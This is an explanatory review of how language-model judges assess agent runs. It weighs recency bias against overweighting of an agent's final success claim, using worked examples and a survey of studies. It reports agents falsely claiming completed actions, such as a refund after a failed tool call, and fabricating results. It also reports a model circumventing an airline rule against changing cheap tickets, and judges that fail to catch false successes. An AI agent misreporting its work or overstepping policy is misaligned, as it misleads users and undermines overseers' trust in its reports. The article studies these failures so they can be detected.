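# Recency bias and the weight of final messages when language models judge agent trajectories

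## How a language model judges an agent's work, and when the ending counts for too much

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools (programs that search a database, edit a file or click a button) as well as write text, and that keeps working until it decides its task is finished. Developers run agents on thousands of tasks at a time and need to know which runs succeeded. Sometimes a script can check this by comparing the database or files with what the task required. But many tasks have no such script, and human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers give the record of the run to another language model, called a judge, and ask it for a verdict.

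Agents usually end a run by reporting that the job is done, and a judge will often pass a failed run that ends this way. The judge may give the ending more weight because it comes last or because it contains the agent's own claim of success. These explanations call for different remedies, since reordering a transcript does not fix a judge that accepts claims too readily. Developers also train agents on verdicts of this kind, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that a report admitting partial work is then rewarded less than one claiming completeness.

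### A run and its record

In an invented run, a customer asks an online shop's agent to refund $40 for a broken lamp. The agent finds the order and calls the shop's refund tool. The payment service does not respond, so the tool returns an error and no money is refunded. The agent then tells the customer, "Your refund has been processed."

The trajectory is the full record of the run: the request, the messages, any reasoning the agent wrote down, and the tool calls and their results. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) represents a trajectory as a goal, a series of steps and a final reply, where each step consists of a thought, a tool call and the resulting observation. The lamp run has two steps, and its final reply is the closing message. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) study agents that operate web browsers, and they define a trajectory as a sequence that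 alternates observations of the page with pairs of reasoning and action, ending on an observation. Whether a trajectory ends with the agent's own words or the state of the web page therefore depends partly on the format.

The environment state is the set of facts the agent had to change, checked without relying on anything the agent wrote. Here it is the shop's payment record, which shows no refund. A failed run in which the agent claims success is a false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) documents this pattern in hundreds of customer-service runs. If the agent had written that the refund did not go through, the run would still have failed, but it would have been an honest failure.

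A judge rarely sees the environment state. It sees a view, which is the part of the trajectory the developer chose to show it. If the view holds only the customer's request and the closing message, no judge can distinguish the lamp run from one in which the refund went through. The effects of the agent's claims and of message position become worth examining when the view includes the error and the judge still passes the run.

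### What a judging prompt contains

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 155 tasks and 516 trajectories for testing judges, and the paper prints its prompts in full. For tasks on files and databases, the prompt for a judge that only reads the trajectory begins by calling the model "an impartial evaluator" whose job is to decide whether the trajectory completes the task description. The judge must use only the task description and the trajectory, check that every requirement is fully satisfied, and answer PASS or FAIL. It may reason before it answers, but it must not propose fixes. The criteria for a PASS come after the trajectory: all required steps must be present, all computations or file operations must be correct, and the output must be in exactly the specified format, with nothing missing and nothing extra. The judge must answer FAIL if any requirement is unmet.

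Nothing in this prompt concerns the agent's own claims. The judge may use them under the rule about permitted information, because a closing message is part of the trajectory, just as a tool result is. (The file-task trajectory that Shi and colleagues print as an example ends with the words "Task completed".) A judge that followed the prompt exactly would look for a successful refund among the tool results, find an error and fail the lamp run. But the prompt has no instruction for cases where a tool result and a message disagree. The corresponding prompt for office software tasks has the judge look for logical steps and for errors or inconsistencies, and it doesn't cover claims either.

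Shi and colleagues word the prompt differently when they give the judge tools of its own. For the same file and database tasks, they tell the judge that the previous agent "claimed to have completed the task above" and instruct it to verify this by inspecting the environment. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as judge, the F1 score (a combined measure of how many successes a judge recognises and how many of its passes are right) rose from 60 without tools to 68 with them on file tasks, and from 66 to 67 on database tasks. Because the instructions changed along with the tools, the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

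A prompt can also include more of the agent's account than its last message. Lù and colleagues show their judge every action with the agent's reasoning for it, followed by the final state of the page, and ask whether the sequence of actions was "successful in achieving the goal". They do not warn the judge that the reasoning might be mistaken.

### Measuring a judge

In another invented example, suppose an agent makes 200 runs, of which 140 succeed and 60 fail. It claims success in 133 of the successful runs (95%) and 30 of the failed ones (50%). Suppose also that the judge checks nothing itself, passing every run in which the agent claims success and failing the rest.

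This judge's recall, the share of successful runs that it passes, is 133 out of 140, or 95%. Its false positive rate, the share of failed runs that it passes, is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Its accuracy is 163 correct verdicts out of 200, or 81.5%. Accuracy is high even though the judge has checked nothing, because most runs succeed and errors on the failed runs therefore have less effect on the total. The false positive rate is a better measure of whether judges credit false claims, but it should be read alongside recall, because a judge can reach a false positive rate of zero by failing every run.

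Results from real judges show why both the false positive rate and recall are necessary. On file tasks, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini without tools passed 42% of the failed runs and recognised only 66% of the successful ones. With tools, these figures were 38% and 75%. On spreadsheet tasks, adding tools cut the false positive rate from 37% to 9% and raised recall from 65% to 75%.

Some authors treat failure as the thing to detect, so "recall" means the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. A second number is still needed, because a judge that flags every run would have perfect recall. Mohammadi inserted known faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave them to several judges. One small model flagged 99% of the faults, but it also flagged all 100 of the clean runs.

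Many judges give a probability or a confidence instead of a verdict, so their false positive rate depends on the threshold chosen. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Say a judge gives three successful runs scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two failed runs scores of 0.85 and 0.4. The success has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random scoring would achieve. Below 0.5, the judge tends to rank failures above successes, and reversing its scores would give a better ranking.

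### Recency bias

Recency bias means giving later material more weight because it comes later, whatever it contains. A simple model makes this exact. Let e₁, e₂, … eₙ stand for the evidence in each turn of the trajectory, positive if it favours success and negative if it favours failure, with a size that reflects its strength. The judge forms a score

S = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

and passes the run if S is above zero. Since the strength of each turn is already in its e, an unbiased judge uses equal weights. In a judge with recency bias the weights w rise with position.

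As an invented example, suppose the turns in the lamp run are worth +1 for finding the order, −4 for the refund error and +2 for the closing message. With equal weights of 1, the score is −1 and the judge fails the run. If each turn counts twice as much as the one before, the weights are 1, 2 and 4, the score is 1 − 8 + 8 = +1, and the run passes. The judge has read the error and given it a larger weight than the order lookup, but the closing message gets an even larger weight because it comes last, so it cancels out the error.

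Later evidence should sometimes override earlier evidence. If the agent had retried the refund and the payment service had confirmed it, the confirmation should override the earlier error because it reports a change in the environment state. That change belongs in e, not w, so a judge that credits a successful retry shows no recency bias.

(The term has another use in writing on judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) it refers to a preference for answers that carry a recent date, which has nothing to do with their place in a transcript.)

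### Claim overweighting

Claim overweighting means giving an agent's statement of success more weight than the evidence for it warrants. To apply the definition one has to know how much weight a statement does warrant, and Bayes' rule supplies the answer. Write P(success) for the chance of success before reading the closing message. Then

P(success | claim) = P(claim | success) × P(success) ÷ P(claim)

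where P(claim) is the overall share of runs in which the agent claims success.

The invented agent from the 200 runs serves here too. It succeeds with probability 0.7, and it claims success in 95% of its successes and 50% of its failures. The top of the fraction is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. Claims from failed runs add 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the bottom, which makes 0.815. Dividing gives about 0.82. The claim has raised the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.82, a real but modest gain. (Counting gives the same result, since 133 of the 163 claims are true.)

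If the agent claimed success in 95% of its failures as well as 95% of its successes, the numerator would still be 0.665, but the denominator would be 0.95. The probability that the agent succeeded would then be 0.7, the same as before it made the claim. When an agent claims success equally often whether or not it has succeeded, the claim is not evidence of success, however confident it sounds.

Suppose the judge of the agent that claims success in half of its failures also sees a tool log containing the refund error, and that such a log is 50 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. (A successful run can still produce this log if the payment went through but the confirmation was lost.) The odds of success start at 7 to 3, or 2.33. The claim is 1.9 times as likely in a successful run as in a failed one (0.95 ÷ 0.5), which raises the odds to 4.43. The log divides them by 50,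 leaving 0.089, or a probability of about 0.08. This calculation assumes that the log and the claim are independent given whether the run succeeded. That is a simplification, but the assumption would have to be far off to make success likely.

A judge that gives the log its full weight and still passes the run is overweighting the claim. To bring the odds back to even, the claim would have to be more than 21 times as likely when a run succeeds as when it fails, but it is actually only 1.9 times as likely.

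### Why the closing message deserves some weight

A judge should still consider the ending, because the closing message is evidence of whether the agent succeeded. In the invented case, a claim of success raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.82. The absence of a claim is stronger evidence. Of the 200 invented runs, 37 end without a claim and only 7 of these succeeded, so the chance falls from 0.7 to about 0.19. The agent carried out the run, so its message may also sum up a long record correctly. For some tasks, such as finding the answer to a question, the message is what the user asked for.

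How much weight a judge should give an agent's final message depends on the agent. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. It solved 290, and it claimed success at the end of 267 of those runs and 64 of the 71 failures. A claim of success therefore raised the probability that the agent had succeeded only from 80.3% to 80.7%. A weaker agent solved 32.1% of the same tasks, and 44.9% of its claims were true. Its claims were more informative than the stronger agent's, even though a larger share of them were false.

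Agents that operate web browsers can be less informative still. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports on agents given tasks that researchers had made harder. Four of the six text-based agents ended 99% to 100% of their runs with the action that signals completion, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Two others used the action in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of the runs they ended that way had also failed. Asking agents for a probability of success does not avoid the problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeed on 22% of tasks predict 77% success.

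An agent's claim that it has finished can be good evidence if the agent must first see a check of its final work. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write code for mechanical parts and measured the resulting shapes exactly. Models that wrote the code in a single attempt claimed completion 98% of the time, and 64% of those claims were right. Since about 64% of all attempts succeeded, a claim gave almost no extra information about whether the part was correct. The researchers then returned measurements of each part to the model and accepted a claim only after the model had seen the measurements of its final version. Under this rule, 96% of claims were right, while about 78% of attempts succeeded. When they gave the same feedback without the rule, only 68% of claims were right.

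The sentence "the task is complete" can justify a large change in a judge's opinion or almost none, depending on how reliable the agent's claims are. A judge that reads a single trajectory usually has no statistics on how often this agent's claims are true, but the tool results, if the judge can see them, are evidence about that particular run.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Recency bias and claim overweighting are different errors, but they are hard to tell apart from a verdict. Taking natural logarithms of the odds turns Bayes' rule into a sum like the one for S. In the refund example, the starting odds contribute +0.85, the error log −3.91 and the claim +0.64. The total is −2.42, which again corresponds to a probability of 0.08. A judge could pass the run by inflating the claim from +0.64 to more than +3.06. It could also pass the run by weighing the claim correctly but giving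 the log less than about 38% of its proper weight because it came earlier. Both errors produce the same verdict, so researchers have to change the ending and see how the judge responds to tell which one occurred.

One way to test for recency bias is to move the closing message earlier in the record without changing its wording. If the message then has less influence on the judgment, some of its influence came from its position. In the toy model with doubling weights, putting the closing message first changes the score from +1 to −12, whereas with equal weights the score stays at −1 in any order. But a report of finished work reads strangely before the work, so moving it may also change its meaning.

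Researchers can reword the agent's claim without moving it. A flat "refund processed" and a warm assurance that the refund has gone through and the customer is all set make the same assertion at the same point. If judges pass more runs with the warm version, position cannot be the cause of the difference, though it might make the difference larger. Rewording therefore isolates the judges' response to the claim more cleanly than moving the claim does.

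Researchers can also remove the closing message, which is the simplest change but the hardest to interpret. If the judge then passes fewer failed runs, the ending mattered, but this could be because it came last or because it made a confident claim. Removing it also makes another turn the last one, which in the lamp run is the refund error itself. To help separate the two explanations, researchers can also test the effect of removing an equally confident claim from the middle of the run. If that effect is just as large, position explains little.

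Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, inserted the same misleading note about an agent's run at different points in what a judge with tools received. The note had about twice as much effect in the system prompt, which comes before everything else, or in a message after the trajectory as it did in the middle of the trajectory. Recency bias alone cannot explain this pattern, because it would make the note weakest in the system prompt. The note's apparent speaker also changed with its position. In the middle it appeared as one of the agent's own turns, and at either end as part of the instructions to the judge. To isolate the effect of position, an experiment has to keep both the wording and the speaker the same.

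## Whether the last turn counts for more in rated conversations and debates

In the last turn of an ordinary conversation or debate, the speaker rarely reports that a job is done. If people or models still give that turn extra weight, it cannot be because they believe a report of success. Researchers have looked for this preference in both people and models and have not always found it.

### People who rate a whole conversation

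Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had paid online workers chat with one of four chatbots, with six messages from each side. After every bot message the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end the worker rated the bot from 1 to 5 on three matching scales. The researchers averaged the marks for each turn into a single number r, averaged the final ratings into F, and fitted

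F = b₀ + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₆r₆ + error

by ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients b that make the squared errors as small as possible. Later turns generally had larger coefficients. Smith and colleagues suggest a possible recency bias, in which workers remember the latest messages best when they rate the whole.

Each of these coefficients measures how much a turn's mark helps to predict the final rating once the other marks are known, which is different from the weight w in the simple model of recency bias. Suppose each mark equals the bot's true quality plus an independent random error, and the final rating equals the true quality exactly. Each best-fitting coefficient is then inversely proportional to the variance of that turn's error. If the error variance at turn 1 is four times that at turn 6, b₆ will be four times b₁, even though the rater has no preference for late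 turns.

Something like this may well have happened. The first messages were mostly greetings, which are poor evidence of a bot's quality. When workers in another part of the study chose between two bots' replies at every turn, their choices were close to even in the first turn or two, and the generally better bot did best in later turns. A late mark may also reflect the whole conversation, because a bot cannot repeat or contradict itself until it has said something. The same worker also gave the last mark and the final rating moments apart, so a passing mood could have affected both. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have had to show the same messages in a different order, but few conversations still make sense when reordered.

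Psychologists can reorder evidence more easily if they present it as separate facts about a case. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain when the order matters. A person updates a belief S, on a scale from 0 to 1, after each piece of evidence x:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here s(xₖ) is the person's evaluation of the k-th piece, and R is the reference point. When people test a hypothesis, R is 0 and s runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The weight wₖ depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. For negative evidence wₖ = αSₖ₋₁, so the same evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. For positive evidence wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁). α and β lie between 0 and 1 and express how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence, respectively.

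The lamp run can serve as an example, with invented values. The belief that the refund went through starts at 0.5, α and β are both 1, and the strengths are −0.8 for the refund error and +0.4 for the closing message. If the error comes first, it cuts the belief to 0.1, and the message then adds 0.4 × 0.9, for a final belief of 0.46. If the message comes first, it raises the belief to 0.7, and the error cuts that to 0.14. In general, putting the positive item last instead of first raises the final belief by αβ times the product of the two strengths, ignoring signs, which here is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The recency effect arises because each item's impact depends on the belief held just before it, so it requires neither forgetting nor a weight based on position. Bayes' rule gives the same final belief in either order, provided the evidence has the same strength in both.

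When people revise their belief after each item, the model predicts recency if the evidence is mixed and no order effect if all the items point the same way. When people answer only once, at the end, the prediction depends on the items. With a few simple items, they tend to treat the first as an anchor and adjust it once for all the rest, which produces primacy (extra weight on early material). With complex items they cannot combine everything at once, so they still update step by step and show recency. In a long series α and β shrink as evidence accumulates, which favours primacy again. A judge gives one verdict at the end of an agent trajectory, which is both complex, favouring recency, and long, favouring primacy. The model also describes people and may not fit a language model.

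### Who has the last word in a debate

An early test with language models used written debates from debate.org, where audience votes decided the winner. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, asked November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the winners. In the original data, the side that spoke last won 67.5% of the debates, so a judge that favours the closing side may just be using a good clue. The researchers therefore selected 1,300 debates in which each side closed equally often and won equally often, whether or not it closed, so that an unbiased judge would have no reason to prefer the closing side.

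GPT-3.5 still favored the side that spoke last. With the sides labelled A and B, it named Pro the winner in 389 of the 642 debates Pro closed (61%), but in only 215 of the 642 Con closed (33%). A chi-square test, which compares the counts with those expected if the verdict were unrelated to who closed, gave p below 0.001 for each of the four sets of labels the researchers tried. GPT-4 had the same preference, but it was much weaker. It chose Pro in 55% of the debates Pro closed and 45% of those Con closed. The phi coefficient, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one, was at most 0.10 for GPT-4, while the counts for GPT-3.5 give about 0.27.

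The labels given to the two sides biased GPT-3.5's verdicts more than speaking order did. When the researchers labelled Pro "1" and Con "-1", the model chose "-1" so often that Con won most verdicts even in debates where Pro spoke last.

Liu, Liu and He compared different debates and did not reorder any of them. Both sides spoke once in every round, so the side that closed the debate had spoken second in every one, and its last speech could attack the opponent without being answered. A judge might reward that unanswered rebuttal for its content. The results are still good evidence that which side spoke last affected these two models' judgments, but they do not separate the effect of the last speech's position from the effect of its content. The researchers warned that later versions of the models might not share these biases.

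In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026) found that human judges instead favored the side that spoke first. They had language models write debates about detective stories with known solutions, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides took turns giving an account of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal, so the side that spoke second had the last word. Each of 369 participants read one debate in order and chose a side. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

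Most of these debates contained a deliberate manipulation, such as needless length or technical jargon on one side. The gap was wider in the debates without manipulation, where 75% of 32 participants were right when the true side spoke first, compared with 32% of 40 when it spoke second. A preference for the ending would have produced the opposite result. Hogarth and Einhorn's model also predicts the opposite, if six long speeches with conflicting evidence count as complex.

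However, the researchers used only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout. The true side spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Comparing the speaking orders therefore also means comparing two pairs of stories, and the stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in those where it spoke second. The last two differ by 22 percentage points, as much as the overall order effect, even though their speaking order was the same. The paper describes the order effect as free of confounding because each order occurred equally often with the truth on either side, but that balance does not make the stories equally hard. To separate the effect of order from that of the story, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

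The same paper lists verdicts from six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers used to screen the debates. They didn't compare people with models in their analysis, but the published figures allow a rough comparison. On the four debates without manipulations, people chose the first speaker in 51 of 72 verdicts, while the models chose the second speaker in 15 of 24. The models' split is too close to even to establish a preference for the ending. But they read the same texts as the people and showed no sign of the people's apparent strong preference for the opening speaker.

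### Similar turns in different places

A debate has only two speaking orders to compare, so researchers can learn more about position by placing one distinctive turn at many points in a conversation. Ivry and Watanabe (2026) did this in *LALM-as-a-Judge* with models that judge the safety of spoken dialogues. They made 24,000 variants from 100 harmless dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. In each variant, GPT-4o rewrote one turn to contain harm of a given kind and severity, and a speech synthesiser voiced it. The judges scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

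The researchers define a judge's sensitivity as the average drop in its score when a dialogue contains a harmful turn, measured at the severity level where that drop is smallest. Position bias is the sensitivity when the harmful turn comes last minus the sensitivity when it comes first. They compute this difference for each dialogue length and average the absolute values.

By this measure, position affected some judges a great deal and others very little. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, given only transcripts, had an average position bias of 0.31, compared with an overall sensitivity of 0.46. Qwen2-Audio, which accepts both sound and text, had a position bias of 0.03 when given only transcripts and 0.29 when also given the recording. The same judge's position dependence can therefore increase about tenfold when its input changes.

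The averages do not show which end of the dialogue had more effect, because they use absolute values. A judge whose score falls by 0.4 for a late threat and 0.1 for an early one has a position bias of +0.3, and a judge with the reverse pattern has −0.3, but both count as 0.3 in the average. Random variation also raises an average of absolute values, and the 100 dialogues were spread over eight lengths, with only about a dozen of each. Ivry and Watanabe mention extra weight on recent turns as one possible cause, but their averages would look the same if the judges had reacted more strongly to the opening. The content also varied with position, because GPT-4o wrote each harmful turn to suit its place, so a threat in a greeting was worded differently from one in a farewell even when both had the same nominal severity.

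Temkit (2026) inserted ready-made turns, which gave more control over their content. *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments") tests whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its next one. Twelve models answered each yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers already filled in. These answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. In 15% of the combinations of model, question and history, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave in a fresh conversation.

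Five earlier turns had about as much effect as fifty. Extreme recency bias could explain this result, because a model that used only the last few turns would be unaffected by the other 45. Temkit therefore tested position directly, using 50-turn histories in which five turns had mostly negative answers and the other 45 were evenly mixed. The five skewed turns came at the start, at the end or spread throughout. The average shifts were 0.36, 0.39 and 0.38 respectively, and a statistical test found no difference between them (p = 0.91).

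(The direction of these shifts is unclear. Temkit describes them as shifts towards "no", but under the paper's scoring formula the negative scores would mean fewer "no" answers. The comparison between positions does not depend on the direction.)

The content of the earlier turns mattered. When Temkit replaced 50 evenly mixed verdicts with 50 trivia questions and their answers, the shift shrank from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano, no longer distinguishable from zero, and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. The position test used only these two small models and 21 code samples, so it could have missed a modest recency effect. The turns that Temkit moved were also verdicts on other items, whereas the steps of an agent's run would be evidence about the item that the model had to judge.

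### Agent trajectories

A limited search found no experiment that moves the same content to different places in an agent trajectory, keeps its speaker the same, and measures the judge's verdict. Brown and colleagues came closest by inserting a misleading note at different positions, but the note's apparent speaker changed along with its position.

Unaltered runs cannot replace such an experiment, because different things happen early and late in them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failures in 88 runs from the Who&When collection. The original fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. A judge that relied mainly on late turns in such runs could be showing recency bias, or it could be using the part of the record where failure is easiest to see.

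Experiments that insert faults into correct runs control the content, but so far they have been used to study other questions. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) made 416 faulty runs of agents working with health records, each with a single fault at a known step, and compared judges by the type of fault, the view and the instructions. The type of fault largely determines where it can go. A skipped laboratory test has to come before the order that depends on it, and a false report of completion belongs in the final answer. Mohammadi also reports results by type of fault. *BabelJudge* (2026) alters agent trajectories in nine ways, including cutting a run off at its midpoint and padding it with extra steps. Cutting a run off removes half of the evidence along with the ending, so it cannot isolate the effect of position.

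A suitable experiment would be easy to build from a read-only check. In the lamp run, the agent could look up the payment record once after the failed refund and find no refund. Researchers could place this lookup directly after the error in one version and several irrelevant steps later, just before the closing message, in another. The tool, its output and the position of the agent's claim of success would be the same in both versions, and none of the steps in between could change the record. If judges failed the run more often when the lookup came late, they would be giving it weight because of its position.

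The best evidence so far that language model judges favor the ending comes from two 2023 OpenAI models that judged debates, and the stronger model showed a much weaker preference. For people, the chatbot ratings suggest recency and the detective debates suggest primacy, but neither study isolates the effect of order. Some audio and text models react differently to harm at the start of a dialogue than at the end, though the direction of the difference is unknown, and two small models showed no effect of position. These studies don't establish that language model judges generally favor the ending, and none of them tested the models that now judge agents.

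Even a preference for the last speaker as strong as GPT-3.5's would probably not be enough to make a judge pass the lamp run. GPT-3.5's verdict counts correspond to a shift of about 0.56 in log odds towards whichever side closed the debate. With the error log in view, the correct total for the lamp run was −2.42, a probability of success of 0.08. Adding 0.56 raises the probability to about 0.13, and adding twice as much raises it to 0.21. The comparison is crude because it applies an average over many debates to one judge's odds on one run, but it suggests that a preference of this size would mainly change verdicts in close cases. Temkit found a similar pattern for the influence of earlier verdicts. Their standardised effect was more than twice as large on questions the model already answered inconsistently as on questions where its answer never varied. A judge that reads a plain refund error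 and still passes the run probably has some other reason, because a run with such an error is not a close case.

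## Customer-service agents that report refunds that were never made

Advani investigated whether judges pass failed runs because the agent claims success. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, and a program checked the environment state at the end of each. Agents often ended failed runs by confidently claiming success, and the judges tested could hardly tell these runs from successful ones. Advani attributes the judges' errors to the confident language, but most of the evidence for this has other explanations.

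### The runs and how Advani sorted them

The runs come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that talk to customers. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written company policy while it uses tools to look up and change records. There are 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks. In airline and retail, only the agent has tools. In telecom, the simulated customer also has tools, and can turn off the phone's airplane mode or check its status bar. Depending on the task, the grading program compares the final database with the expected one, checks that the agent gave the customer certain information, or tests a condition such as whether the phone has service.

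Advani collected published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 8,146 had succeeded and 1,730 had failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for two sets of phrases. The first set signals a completed action ("successfully", "has been", "you're all set"), and the second signals an admission or a handover ("I cannot", "shall I proceed", "transferred to a human"). A failed run counts as a false success if its last message matches only the first set, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

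| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The phrase sets are crude. "Has been" alone counts as a claim of completion, so a failed run with the message "your request has been denied" would be labelled a false success unless the message also contained a phrase from the second set. To check the labels, Advani compared them with human judgments of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. They agreed in 91.5% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.86. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the human label was "ambiguous". The labels are therefore a good guide to what the agent said at the end, at least outside the 361 ambiguous cases, which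 were not checked.

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The two Claude models were at 30% to 35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 were at about 40% to 50%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it acts, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action must have worked, not checks of whether it had. These percentages combine all three domains, so a model that fails mostly in telecom, where false successes are rare, will have a lower percentage than one that fails mostly in retail, even if both have the same rate within each domain.

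Advani suggests that false successes may be rare in telecom because the customer can check the result, but treats this as a hypothesis, since there is only one such domain and it has only 15 false successes. A customer whose phone still has no signal is likely to say so, which gives the agent little reason to report success. But telecom tasks also fail for different reasons than airline tasks, where an agent can fail by doing what the customer asked if the policy forbids it.

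### When the claim is true and the run still fails

Advani defines a false success as a run in which the agent claims an action that did not occur. But the sorting procedure uses only the last message and the grade, so it doesn't check the claim against the tool calls. If an agent makes a forbidden change and reports it accurately, the procedure still counts the run as a false success.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes such a run in the airline domain. A customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark fails the run because the reservation should still exist, but a judge passes the run. In Im's airline runs without added safeguards, agents made a change where none was allowed 19.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% in retail.

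One of the models in Advani's corpus is known to behave this way. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model found ways around a rule against modifying the cheapest airline tickets. It sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the ticket to a class that allows changes and then changed the flight. The correct answer under the grading was a refusal, so these runs lowered the model's score. The score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% on a version of the airline tasks in which Anthropic had corrected this and other faults.

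Some of the expected answers are also wrong. τ²-bench took its airline and retail domains from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, these faults include answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights the policy forbids it to cancel. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found retail instructions such as "pay with the credit card" for customers with several cards on file. An agent that charges a card other than the expected one and reports the payment accurately may still fail. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, later corrected expected actions in all three domains, according to its *τ³-Bench* announcement. Advani cites the *SABER* audit but uses the benchmark's grades as ground truth.

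Agents also report things that never happened. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes tests in which researchers made tools fail on purpose, as the payment service does in the lamp run. Between 6% and 26% of these runs ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. It is unknown how many of Advani's 616 cases are of this kind. The number matters for the judge test because a judge can catch an invented refund by looking for the refund call, but has to know the policy to catch a forbidden cancellation.

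### What the judges were asked and how they scored

For the judge test, Advani drew about 300 runs from the corpus, with roughly 95 false successes, 105 successes and 105 honest failures. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge returned a verdict on whether the agent had completed the user's task, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani converted the verdict and confidence into a failure score, so that "completed" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1 and "not completed" with confidence 0.9 stayed 0.9.

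Each judge saw every run under five conditions:

- the whole transcript;
- the transcript without the closing message;
- the whole transcript with a checklist, which asked among other things whether the tool results showed success;
- only the user's requests and the tool calls and results, with all of the agent's text removed;
- the whole transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn before answering.

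Three judges were also tested in a sixth condition, in which the prompt began with the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
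| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent text | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| With task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

The highest AUROC is 0.640, so in 36% of pairs (counting ties as half) the judge gave the successful run a higher failure score than the failed one. Most of the other values are close to chance. Advani also tried different wordings of the question, including one that warned that agents sometimes claim to have finished without taking the required actions. None of them raised the AUROC above 0.65.

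Part of this poor performance may come from the grades and not the judges. Suppose a share f of the runs labelled false successes look just like real successes to the judge, because the answer key is wrong or because the judge doesn't know the policy the agent broke. On these runs even an otherwise perfect judge can only guess, so its AUROC is

(1 − f) × 1 + f × 0.5 = 1 − f/2.

If f were 0.4, the ceiling would be 0.8. A perfect judge would score 0.64 only if f were 0.72. Faulty grades and missing policies could therefore explain much of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

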